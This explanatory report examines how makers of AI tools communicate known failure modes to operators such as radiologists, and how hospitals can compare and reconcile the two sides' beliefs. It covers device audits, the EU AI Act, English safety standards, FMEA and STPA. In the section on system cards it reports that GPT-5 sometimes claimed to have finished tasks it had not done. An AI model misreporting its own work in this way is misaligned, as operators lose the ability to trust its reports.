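If a developer states a weakness in one of these documents, somebody at the company knew about it, but an omission is harder to interpret. If the manual for the hypothetical haemorrhage tool doesn't mention brain surgery patients, the company may never have tested the tool on them, may have tested too few to notice a problem, or may have reported the result in another document.

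### From a test result to the radiologist's screen

Suppose the company does know that its tool misreads 40% of post-surgical scans. That information can still be lost at several points before it helps a radiologist.

The first is the summary of the test results. A sales sheet may give only the tool's overall accuracy, which doesn't help operators decide which scans to reread. Small tests make the problem worse. The median sample size was 300 among summaries of US devices that gave one, according to Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. In a test of 300 scans, about 30 would be post-surgical, and if the tool got 12 of them wrong, its true error rate for such scans could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. A cautious statistician might leave out such an uncertain figure. If the affected group were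 one patient in 100, the test would include only about three of them, and the company might not notice anything wrong.

Lawyers may then soften the wording, for example from "misreads four in ten scans after brain surgery" to "performance may vary in patients with altered anatomy". The vaguer wording protects the company in many situations, including some it has not tested, but a radiologist could not tell from it that errors are 20 times as common after surgery.

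Next, the document goes to the hospital's purchasing team, perhaps months before any radiologist uses the tool. The team also has to check the price, contract and data protection. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has cut the number of questions in its standard assessment form for digital products by 25%, partly to remove overlap with other checks. A shorter form may get more careful answers, but someone still has to pass them on to the radiology department.

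Training can also fall short. An hour's session may cover how to open the tool and respond to a flag, with only a minute on its limits, and staff who join later may learn only from colleagues. Finally, the radiologist has to remember the weakness while reading a post-surgical scan on a busy night. The tool could display a reminder on just those scans if it had access to the patient's surgical history. Without that access, the developer must put the reminder on every scan or on none. A reminder that appears only on post-surgical scans is worth reading because the tool is wrong on 40% of them, compared with 5.8% of all scans.

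If 80% of usable warnings got through each of these five stages, only about a third would reach the radiologist (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even if nobody tried to hide anything.

### What audits of medical devices found

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each AI device it clears. Lin and colleagues examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Nearly all went through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only 42 summaries (6.1%) mentioned any potential risk to health, and 29 (4.2%) mentioned algorithm errors, such as false positives. About a quarter gave the device's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, and 31 described the make-up of the study population.

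Any learned model makes some errors, so the devices described in the other 662 summaries must make errors that the summaries leave out. Companies had also recalled 40 of the devices, almost as many as had summaries that mentioned a risk. Most of the recalls concerned software. One recall involved a device whose sensitivity was so low that it delayed diagnosis, and another involved a device whose label lacked precautionary statements.

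A more recent audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), looked for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI in FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025. It reports that 24.7% of 519 summaries had no evidence on any of the six, and that none covered all six. The 24.7% figure probably understates the gap, because 586 of the original 1,105 summaries had already been excluded for containing no relevant evidence. If those exclusions were correct, about 65% (714 of 1,105) had no evidence.

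| Evidence on | Share of the 519 analysed | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, such as performance on noisy images | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Performance at other sites or on other equipment | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability, such as testing with clinicians | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness, such as results for separate groups of patients | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability, such as logs and records of the data | 8.3% | 3.9% |
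| Explainability, such as highlighting the area behind a result | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Among the 519, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, so companies seem to have become more likely to publish where a device performs worse. This is encouraging, because separate results for different patients could reveal a weakness like the one on post-surgical scans. But the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%, which suggests that companies have become less likely to publish how clinicians cope with a device.

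*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Only 15.5% of their summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients a device correctly clears).

All three audits examined public summaries, but a hospital that buys a device also receives its instructions, which may contain more information. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that when an item is missing, the company may not have done the work or may only have left it unpublished. The audits therefore show what a hospital can find out before it contacts the company, but not everything the company tells it.

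### What the makers of language models disclose

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though the researchers also changed some of the questions. A low score does not necessarily mean that users lack the warnings they need, because the index also covers matters such as training data and computing power, which are of little use to a nurse.

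Products built on these models may come with even less information. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* examined companies that sell AI to vets. On a transparency score weighted for clinical risk, makers of imaging tools averaged 13.1%. Makers of generative and "ambient" tools, which include software for writing up consultations, averaged 1.8%, and at least half of them scored zero. Among the imaging companies, 36.8% published accuracy figures such as sensitivity, compared with 2.1% of the others. Accuracy may be harder to define for a page of notes than for an X-ray, but that does not explain why so many companies disclosed nothing.

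System cards contain far more, but most of it is not for frontline workers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, an August 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced, describes a test in which researchers asked questions about charts but removed the images. GPT-5's reasoning version still answered as if it could see the chart in about 9% of cases, compared with 87% for an earlier model, o3. Knowing this, a caseworker can check that a document has uploaded before trusting a summary of it. The card also reports that GPT-5 sometimes reported finishing work it had not done, so a worker can, for instance, try opening a file that the model was supposed to save.

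Other results in the card are harder to use. OpenAI reported that the model made 65% fewer factual errors than o3, but this does not help a caseworker decide which facts to check, and someone who never used o3 cannot turn it into an error rate. The card's long sections on biological weapons and on attempts to get round the model's safeguards matter to governments and security specialists, but a caseworker has no use for them.

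A worker can act on a failure only if it happens under a condition they can see, such as a missing attachment, and they have time to make the necessary check. A developer could pick these failures out of a system card and list them on one page, but would have to redo the page for each new version of the model.

### The European rules

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this information compulsory for high-risk systems. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must supply clear and complete instructions that state the accuracy deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. The developer of the haemorrhage tool would have to disclose the tool's weakness after brain surgery.

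Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents to the developer. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of the three articles requires anyone to check what operators believe about when the system fails.

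None of the three applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

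Many systems will have longer to comply. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that sold the haemorrhage tool to a private hospital in July 2028 and never significantly changed its design would not have to comply. The European Commission can also limit Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices where existing device law gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

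The 2026 regulation also introduced a duty to tell other developers, but not operators, about a system's "known limitations and failure modes". This applies when, for example, one company turns another's general-purpose system into a high-risk product. The original developer must then tell the new one what it knows, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should use its system this way. This could help a firm that builds a hospital product on someone else's language model, but the firm would still have to pass the information on to the hospital.

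The same regulation weakened the Act's rule on training. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU lawmakers argued that the stricter rule burdened small firms.

### American guidance

The United States relies more on recommendations. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed on ten principles for developing medical AI. One is that users should have clear information about a device's intended use, its performance in relevant subgroups, the data behind it and its known limitations. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that recommended putting such details in the labels of AI-enabled devices and included an example model card. FDA guidance does not bind companies, and the audits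 suggest that many had not followed the 2021 principles in their public summaries.

The FDA also lets a company file a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how it may modify a model without applying for clearance again. The audit of 2024 devices found such plans in 16.7% of summaries. The FDA recommends disclosing the plan to users on the label, because an update may change the device's performance. A radiologist who read that label would learn that old checking habits might need to change, but not which scans to check instead.

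### England's paired standards

England does more than the EU or the US to make developers and deployers write to each other about risk. Standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to identify and reduce the system's risks to patients. DCB0160 requires the organisation that uses the system to do the same for its own setting. Each must produce a safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in this work.

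*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), by a specialist at NHS England, explains how the DCB standards relate to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices. The DCB standards require the manufacturer to give the hospital its safety case report, including any "transferred" controls, which are precautions the manufacturer relies on the hospital to take. ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to keep its risk file private and disclose only the remaining risks, in the instructions or labelling.

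Transferred controls address cases where each side assumes the other will catch a failure. If the maker of the haemorrhage tool expects a senior radiologist to reread post-surgical scans, it has to say so in writing, and the hospital has to decide whether it has enough senior radiologists to do this. But the standards may not cover the tool. They apply to medical software that is part of a health IT system, such as the hospital's image archive, but not to standalone medical software.

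The standards also have less legal force than many people assume. Health organisations need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes them as mandatory. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from suppliers.

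Compliance is poor in any case. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 replied. Of the digital tools for which the organisations gave information about safety records, 17.3% had both reports and 70.1% had neither. The figures cover all digital tools, not just AI, and a tool without the reports may still be safe. But a hospital with neither report has no record that anyone passed on information about known failures or planned for them.

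The same researchers later looked into the causes. BMJ Group, which published the follow-up in August 2026, reports that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers each. The first study found an average of 107 digital tools per trust. Assuming 220 working days a year, that leaves less than three days of officer time for each tool annually, and many of the officers had other duties too. Some organisations could not answer the original questions because they had no central register of their tools. Without one, a hospital might not know which department to tell when a supplier reports a new fault.

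Focus groups held by NHS England in 2025 found that the standards did not adequately cover AI or monitoring after a system goes live, and that checks on compliance were too weak. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Safehand (2025) reviewed the standards and proposed requiring manufacturers to tell customers promptly about newly discovered safety problems. It suggested a short notice describing the problem, the possible effect on patients, any workaround and the date of the repair, because a full safety case report is a slow way to deliver urgent news.

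### Unread warnings and misplaced blame

Fuller disclosure helps because a radiologist who knows that the system is weak on post-surgical scans can spend the available time on those scans. Critics object that people don't read long documents, and that warnings let developers blame operators for failures that operators could not have prevented.

The first objection has good support, though little of the evidence concerns AI manuals. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people, most of them students, to join a fictional social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child. Clinicians have more reason to read a device's instructions than students have to read a website's terms, but they also ignore warnings that appear too often. In a 2006 review of prescribing software,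 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable.

General warnings may do little even when people read them. In the pattern-classification experiment described earlier, participants were warned that the AI could be wrong but not told which patterns to distrust. The warning barely reduced their errors at first.

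These findings count against long and vague warnings more than against disclosure. A developer can give the hospital's safety officer the full test results and give the radiologist one sentence about brain surgery. But the radiologist may then assume that the tool is reliable on everything else, and in the example, 18 of the 58 errors are on routine scans.

The second objection is that written warnings can shift blame to operators after a failure. In many US states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, so a sentence in a manual can move legal responsibility from the company to the clinician. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion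 of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. But a warning does not always protect the company. The Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the Key Largo crash even though its manual told drivers to stay alert.

Whether a warning shifts blame unfairly depends on whether the operator can follow it. Suppose the developer of the haemorrhage tool instructs radiologists in the manual to verify every result. On paper, the radiologist is then responsible for all 58 errors in 1,000 scans, but a radiologist who has time to check only 100 scans, chosen at random, would catch about five. The radiologist could follow an instruction to reread the 100 post-surgical scans. If the hospital doesn't provide time even for that, the written instruction is evidence against the hospital.

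Companies also have a commercial reason to disclose little. If one reports a 40% error rate for patients who have had brain surgery and a competitor has never tested its product on such patients, the competitor's product looks safer. Voluntary model cards therefore put the company that tested more thoroughly at a disadvantage. A rule requiring both companies to report results for the same groups of patients would remove that disadvantage, and buyers could see which company had not done the test.

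## Ways to find out what each side expects

A manual contains only what a developer chose to write down, and operators seldom write down what they expect of a system. A hospital that wants to compare their beliefs therefore has to ask both groups. Some methods bring out people's reasons, and others measure how accurate their beliefs are.

### Interviews built around an expert diagram

In *Risk Communication* (2001), Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues describe the mental-models method, which comes from research on informing the public about hazards. Experts begin by drawing an influence diagram, which shows the decision someone faces and the factors that affect its outcome, with arrows from each factor to whatever it influences. For the hypothetical haemorrhage tool, the decision is whether to reread a scan. One arrow might run from past brain surgery to a wrong all-clear, and another from a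 queue of waiting patients to a hurried reading.

Interviewers then talk to operators without showing them the diagram. They start with an open prompt such as "Tell me how this tool behaves", follow up on whatever the person mentions, and only then raise other topics. Afterwards they match each statement to the diagram. If no radiologist mentions surgery, the radiologists may have a gap in their knowledge. If several say that flags arrive too late on busy nights and the diagram doesn't include this, either the radiologists are mistaken or the experts have missed something.

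A questionnaire in the operators' own words then measures how common each belief is in a larger group. Finally, the team drafts a warning or a training session and tests it. Morgan and colleagues argue that communication should focus on what people need to know and don't already know, so the interviews also help the team decide what to leave out.

Researchers who have used the method in several fields report that it produces communications people understand better. Their evidence comes from informing the public about hazards that experts usually know more about. The developer of a learned model may be wrong about the model, so a hospital should not assume the developer's diagram is correct. It can ask radiologists to draw one too, and test the points where the two diagrams differ. It should also interview engineers individually, because a diagram that a team has agreed on may leave out one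 member's doubts.

The main drawback is the effort required. *The Limits of Science Communication?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a version that involves focus groups and a seemingly intensive schedule of meetings. Guessing what the other side thinks is an unreliable substitute, because people overestimate how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ, according to *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, from the same magazine. The interviews are most useful at the start of a project, when nobody yet knows which questions to ask, but they don't measure whether anyone's beliefs are accurate.

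### Prompting people with scenarios

The study of AI agents found that open questions miss many failures people have experienced, so an interviewer should follow them with short scenarios. For each scenario, the interviewer asks whether it has happened, how often, and how the person noticed. The interviewer should record the unprompted answers separately, because they show which failures come to mind when an operator is deciding what to check.

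Larwood and colleagues list questions for safety analysts that can be turned into scenarios. The questions cover how consistently a system responds to the same input, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of what the system was designed for. An interviewer could ask a radiologist, "Have you ever run the same scan twice and got different results?" Larwood and colleagues illustrate their approach with an invented example and report no trial, so it is unclear whether these questions uncover more failures than others would.

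Prompts can also lead people to remember things that didn't happen. Including a failure that the tool cannot produce is one way to check for this. If 3 of 20 radiologists say they have seen it, then 4 of 20 reporting another failure is weak evidence that it happened, while 14 of 20 is strong evidence. Prompted recall suits a deployer that needs a list of past failures quickly. It misses failures that nobody noticed, and probably those that the writer of the scenarios didn't imagine.

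### Predictions made before the results

In a prediction test, developers and operators say how often a system will fail on a set of cases, and then somebody runs the system to find out. It is the most direct way to measure whose beliefs are more accurate. A hospital could run one in five steps:

1. Agree in writing what counts as a failure.
2. Choose conditions that operators can recognise before they see the output, such as a poor image.
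3. Collect new cases with known answers from the place where the operators work, with enough cases for each condition.
4. Ask each person privately to predict the error rate for each condition, and to guess what the other group will predict.
5. Run the system and compare the results with the predictions.

The guesses about the other group matter because a developer may predict a weakness correctly and wrongly assume that operators know about it.

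Researchers have mostly tried such tests on users. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants predicted how accurate an AI agent would be over rounds of 12 trivia questions, and earned more for closer predictions. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) argue that this test suits translation poorly. A standard quality score may penalise small stylistic faults and overlook an error that matters to the reader.

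One study tested people's predictions through their choices. Forty-five people read English machine translations of spoken French and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate AI model then used the passage to answer a question. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, minus a deduction for each sentence sent, and lost 6 points if they missed the sentence that caused a wrong answer. Those with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, while those with basic French tended to send more sentences to be safe. People noticed incomplete or unnatural sentences most readily and had the most trouble with errors linked to the topic.

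The choice of passages limits what this test can measure. Han and colleagues picked 11 of the 16 because the translation led to a wrong answer. A participant who accepted everything would have ended with −6 points (5 × 12 − 11 × 6), and one who sent everything would have ended with zero, so participants had to tell good sentences from bad ones. But someone who correctly believed that the system usually works would have done badly at first.

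People can predict a system's behaviour accurately without understanding it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) found that participants whose mental model completely matched an algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. But 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with a mental model that matched the objective poorly or not at all. Their rules of thumb might stop working after an update, so a hospital should also ask people to explain their predictions.

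Builders can be too optimistic about their own work. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its undesirable ones. The study compared their predictions with measurements of the model's internal activity, which may not match what users would see.

### A worked prediction test

Suppose that a developer and a group of operators predict an image-reading tool's error rates under three conditions. All the figures are invented.

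| Condition | Developer | Operators | Average of the two | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 2% | 5% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Poor images | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Rare conditions | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 22% |

The mean squared error summarises how far off each set of predictions is. It squares each difference from the observed rate and averages the squares, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones.

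Developer: (0.01² + 0.20² + 0.02²) / 3 = (0.0001 + 0.0400 + 0.0004) / 3 = 0.0135

Operators: (0.02² + 0.05² + 0.17²) / 3 = (0.0004 + 0.0025 + 0.0289) / 3 = 0.0106

Average: (0.005² + 0.075² + 0.095²) / 3 = (0.000025 + 0.005625 + 0.009025) / 3 = 0.0049

The average does better than either group because they make their large mistakes in different places. The developer badly underestimates errors on poor images, where the operators are nearly right, and the operators badly underestimate errors on rare conditions, where the developer is nearly right. The gain depends on how much the two sets of predictions differ:

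error of the average = mean of the two errors − ¼ × mean squared difference between the predictions

Here that is 0.01205 − ¼ × 0.0286 = 0.0049. The error of the average can never exceed the mean of the two groups' errors, but it can exceed the better group's error. Suppose the operators had predicted 4%, 26% and 20%, for an error of 0.0002. Averaging their predictions with the developer's would raise the error to 0.0031. Averaging also doesn't help when both groups make the same mistake. If both had predicted 5% for rare conditions, the average would also be 5%.

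Even in the original example, using the operators' prediction for poor images and the developer's for the other two conditions is more accurate than averaging, with an error of 0.0010. The hospital would need a reason to choose this combination before seeing the results, for example that operators handle poor images every day while the developer has collected rare cases from many hospitals.

The mean squared error also gives each condition equal weight. If 80% of images are clear, 18% are poor and 2% involve rare conditions, the weighted error is 0.0073 for the developer, 0.0013 for the operators and 0.0012 for the average, so the average is barely more accurate than the operators' estimates alone. The measure also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although expecting too few errors usually does more harm to patients.

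Rare failures are hard to test for because a random sample contains so few of them. Among 1,000 images, only about 20 would involve rare conditions, and the tool would get four or five of those wrong. A hospital can deliberately collect 50 such images, but if the tool got 11 of them wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. That range includes the developer's estimate of 20%, but the operators' estimate of 5% would be clearly too low.

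Collecting extra rare cases can also mislead people about the tool's overall error rate. With 50 images from each condition, the tool would get about 17% wrong, compared with about 7% in everyday use. The hospital should report each condition separately and weight the overall rate by how common each condition is. It should also tell participants that the sample is not typical, because people extrapolate from the answers they have seen.

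### Listing failures together

A prediction test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can suggest more conditions. A team lists each step of a process and, for each step, how it could go wrong, the effect, the cause, and how someone would detect the failure. The team then scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

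In a joint failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), developers and operators should first work separately so that a confident engineer or a senior doctor doesn't set everyone else's answers. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* used this arrangement with two hospital teams. A Singapore team was planning a home-dialysis programme, and a London team had decades of experience with one. They did their analyses independently and then adjusted them together.

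Scores from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can reveal where the two sides disagree. Suppose both rate a missed bleed after brain surgery 9 for severity and 4 for likelihood, but the developer gives it 3 for detection and the radiologists give it 8, where a higher score means the failure is harder to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives risk priority numbers of 108 and 288. If the team settles on a figure in between, it hides the disagreement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by linking each type of failure to its causes, observable signals and controls. Asking both sides to name the signal would show why their detection scores differ.

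A small overlap between a developer's list of possible failures and an operators' list is weak evidence that their beliefs differ, because teams with similar knowledge can also produce different lists. In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two teams in the same English hospital trust analyse the use of two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. A hospital could check how much operators' lists vary by having two teams of operators write theirs separately.

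Teams also miss common failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two antibiotic analyses with 22 incidents that staff had reported. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The paper also explains why the risk priority number is unsound. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 isn't twice a severity of 4, and multiplying them can produce arbitrary results. If detection is 8, severity 3 with likelihood 8 and severity 8 with likelihood 3 both give 192. Raising severity by one point increases the result to 256 in the first case and 216 in the second.

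Language models can draft the list faster, but their scores are inconsistent, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025). A team that uses one should have its staff write their own lists first. Otherwise, the lists will reflect the model's output instead of what the staff expect.

FMEA suits a process with clear steps and a team that needs a list of specific failures to work through, but it suits general-purpose models less well. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 industry practitioners, some of whom doubted that anyone could divide a large model into separate functions. They also noticed that FMEA gives no framework for analyzing how people and the system interact.

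### Tracing decisions and feedback

Harm can also occur when every component works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars brought car ferries in Washington state to a standstill. The cars had an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they do on a ferry. An analyst checking the device for faults might have found none.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's theory of accidents to such cases. Stakeholders first name the losses they want to prevent. The analysts then draw a control structure, which shows who directs whom or what, and what feedback comes back. For each decision, they ask when it would be dangerous to make it, omit it or mistime it. Finally, they work out why somebody might do so, including what that person might wrongly believe. For the haemorrhage tool, part of the result might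 look like this:

| Who decides | Unsafe decision | Belief behind it | Feedback that could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Accepts an all-clear on a post-surgical scan without rereading it | The tool reads these scans as well as any others | Reports of bleeds that other hospitals found later |
| Company | Sells the tool without a warning about these scans | Radiologists reread them anyway | Records of which scans radiologists reread |
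| Hospital | Allows no time for rereading | The company has fixed any serious weakness | Test results for post-surgical patients |

The beliefs in the table are guesses until somebody asks the developers and operators. STPA is useful because it identifies which beliefs matter and what information would correct them. It also covers the developer's beliefs about operators, which an FMEA of the tool alone could easily leave out.

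Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods on image generators in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who developed or evaluated such models. One researcher then led three analyses with each method, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. Only STPA identified failures between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late. Neither group took part in the analyses, so the study doesn't show how well artists and developers would work together.

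Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and more, at lower cost. They developed or teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot was about service reliability, and hindsight may have made the incidents look easier to prevent.

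STPA takes more skill than the other methods. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says users need training and practice with a qualified instructor, and a later tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), offers extra structure for beginners who get stuck on the last step. STPA considers the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so a hospital still needs test results to decide which problem to deal with first. It is worth the effort when a failure could cause serious harm and responsibility is split between several organisations.

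### Matrices for a system that doesn't exist yet

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers seven matrices to use before a system is built, when there are no failures to recall or predictions to test. In the paper, "mismatch" means a gap between the performance a task needs and what a model can realistically achieve, not a difference between two groups' beliefs.

The researchers started from an existing matrix with three levels of expertise a task requires and three levels of performance a model needs to be useful. Counting steps takes little expertise, while finding cancer in a tissue image takes a lot. A moderately accurate voicemail transcript is useful, but a court needs an excellent one. To find other sources of risk, the researchers analysed 774 cases: 261 that involved harm, 449 industry case studies and 64 widely used applications. They turned the risk factors they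 found into the seven matrices, which mark areas of high and low risk.

The matrices can also show where developers' and operators' beliefs differ if each group places the planned system on them separately. The maker of the haemorrhage tool might say moderate performance is enough because a radiologist checks every result, while the radiologists might say it has to be excellent because they have no time to check. The two sides would then have found a serious disagreement before the company spent anything on training a model.

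There is little evidence yet that the matrices predict harm. Saxena and colleagues tried them on six existing systems whose outcomes they could already have known. About 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers gave feedback, but the paper doesn't mention any frontline operators among them. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often AI causes harm, because the researchers merged similar incidents and left out deliberate misuse. The matrices are best for deciding whether to build something or how to narrow its purpose, and would not reveal that a finished tool fails when used after brain surgery.

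### Why people give misleading answers

Operators may fear that describing a failure will get them blamed for missing it. They will then report many errors they caught and few they accepted. For example, 2 of 20 radiologists might admit to accepting a wrong all-clear in a survey with names attached, compared with 9 of 20 in an anonymous one. An operator who expects criticism also has a reason to exaggerate how often the tool is wrong.

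How a question is framed can reduce the fear of blame. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking because it didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked for longer than they needed to. A manager could have blamed the pilots for pressing too hard. Similarly, an interviewer who asks a radiologist what the screen showed will probably hear more than one who asks why the radiologist missed the bleed. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports that staff took part in an FMEA without feeling blamed by top management, but this is the researchers' own assessment. Who asks the questions also matters. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, the researcher leading the teams also worked in the department, and the paper acknowledges that this may have affected the teamwork.

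Developers have commercial reasons to say little, since a competitor or a customer's lawyer could use an admitted weakness. Rismani and colleagues note that companies generally treat problems with their internal processes as confidential. Developers may therefore leave answers blank, use vague phrases such as "performance may vary", or repeat the published accuracy as their prediction. But a developer who is honestly optimistic would also predict few errors. To help distinguish caution from optimism, an independent person could collect confidential predictions from engineers and keep them sealed until the test is over. If the engineers predict many more errors than the company does officially, optimism doesn't explain the company's low figure.

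The two sides may also be predicting different things. In the worked example, the developer predicted a 5% error rate on poor images and the observed rate was 25%. Suppose the tool refused to read 20 of 100 poor images and misread five. If only the operators count refusals as failures, as could happen with the heart-scan software, they would count 25 failures and the developer five, so the developer's prediction would be right by its own count. Averaging 5% with the operators' 30% would then make no sense, because only the operators' figure includes refusals. The hospital can avoid this by recording refusals and misreadings separately and asking both sides to predict each.

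## Ways to bring the two sets of beliefs together

Once a hospital knows where its radiologists and its supplier disagree about a tool, it can try to correct whichever side is wrong. For example, a radiologist may learn that the haemorrhage tool performs poorly on scans taken after brain surgery (a change in belief), start rereading those scans (a change in reliance), and find more of the missed bleeds (a gain in accuracy). Each step can happen without the next, because the radiologist may have no time to reread the scans, or may reread them and still make a mistake.

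### Short descriptions of where a system fails

The easiest correction is to show operators a sentence on the screen about how the AI performs on one kind of case. Cabrera and colleagues call this a behaviour description. They argue that it should help people decide what to do, be easy to remember, and cover only failures that are common or serious.

One experiment tested notes describing where an AI performs badly, using 225 online workers and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus a note whenever an item belonged to a group the AI handled badly. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and told participants that it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one weak group and one of five from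 another. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

People who had both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone on reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points) and on birds (by 0 to 16). They did not differ significantly on satellite images, which people labelled about 90% correctly without help. The fairest test of the descriptions is a comparison with the AI's answers alone, and this showed no significant difference in overall accuracy in any task. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker, where the AI's wrong answers made people less accurate than if they had worked alone and the descriptions reversed that drop.

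In the review task, people did not use the warning to make better decisions. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who reads that the AI is 20% accurate on this type of review can choose the opposite answer. Reversing the AI's answers on both weak groups of reviews and accepting the rest would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. Accepting every answer would have given 73%, and participants averaged less than that even with the descriptions. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage, but the study did not test this.

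The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. A deployer that evaluated a warning with a satisfaction survey could therefore miss its effect on people's work.

### Lessons before people start

A deployer can also teach operators about a system before they use it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the writing of the lessons. Their software needs three records for each practice case: the person's answer without help, the AI's answer, and whether people chose to use the AI. It then searches for groups of similar cases where people's habits cost them most:

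gain from a rule = errors under people's present habit − errors if they follow the rule

Suppose people ignore the AI on 100 pictures of empty roads at night and make 30 errors, but would make 18 if they used it. A rule to use the AI on such pictures would prevent 12 errors. The method thus looks for cases where people are mistaken about the AI, which are not always the cases where the AI is weakest. A language model describes each group of pictures in words and revises the description when it finds pictures that don't fit.

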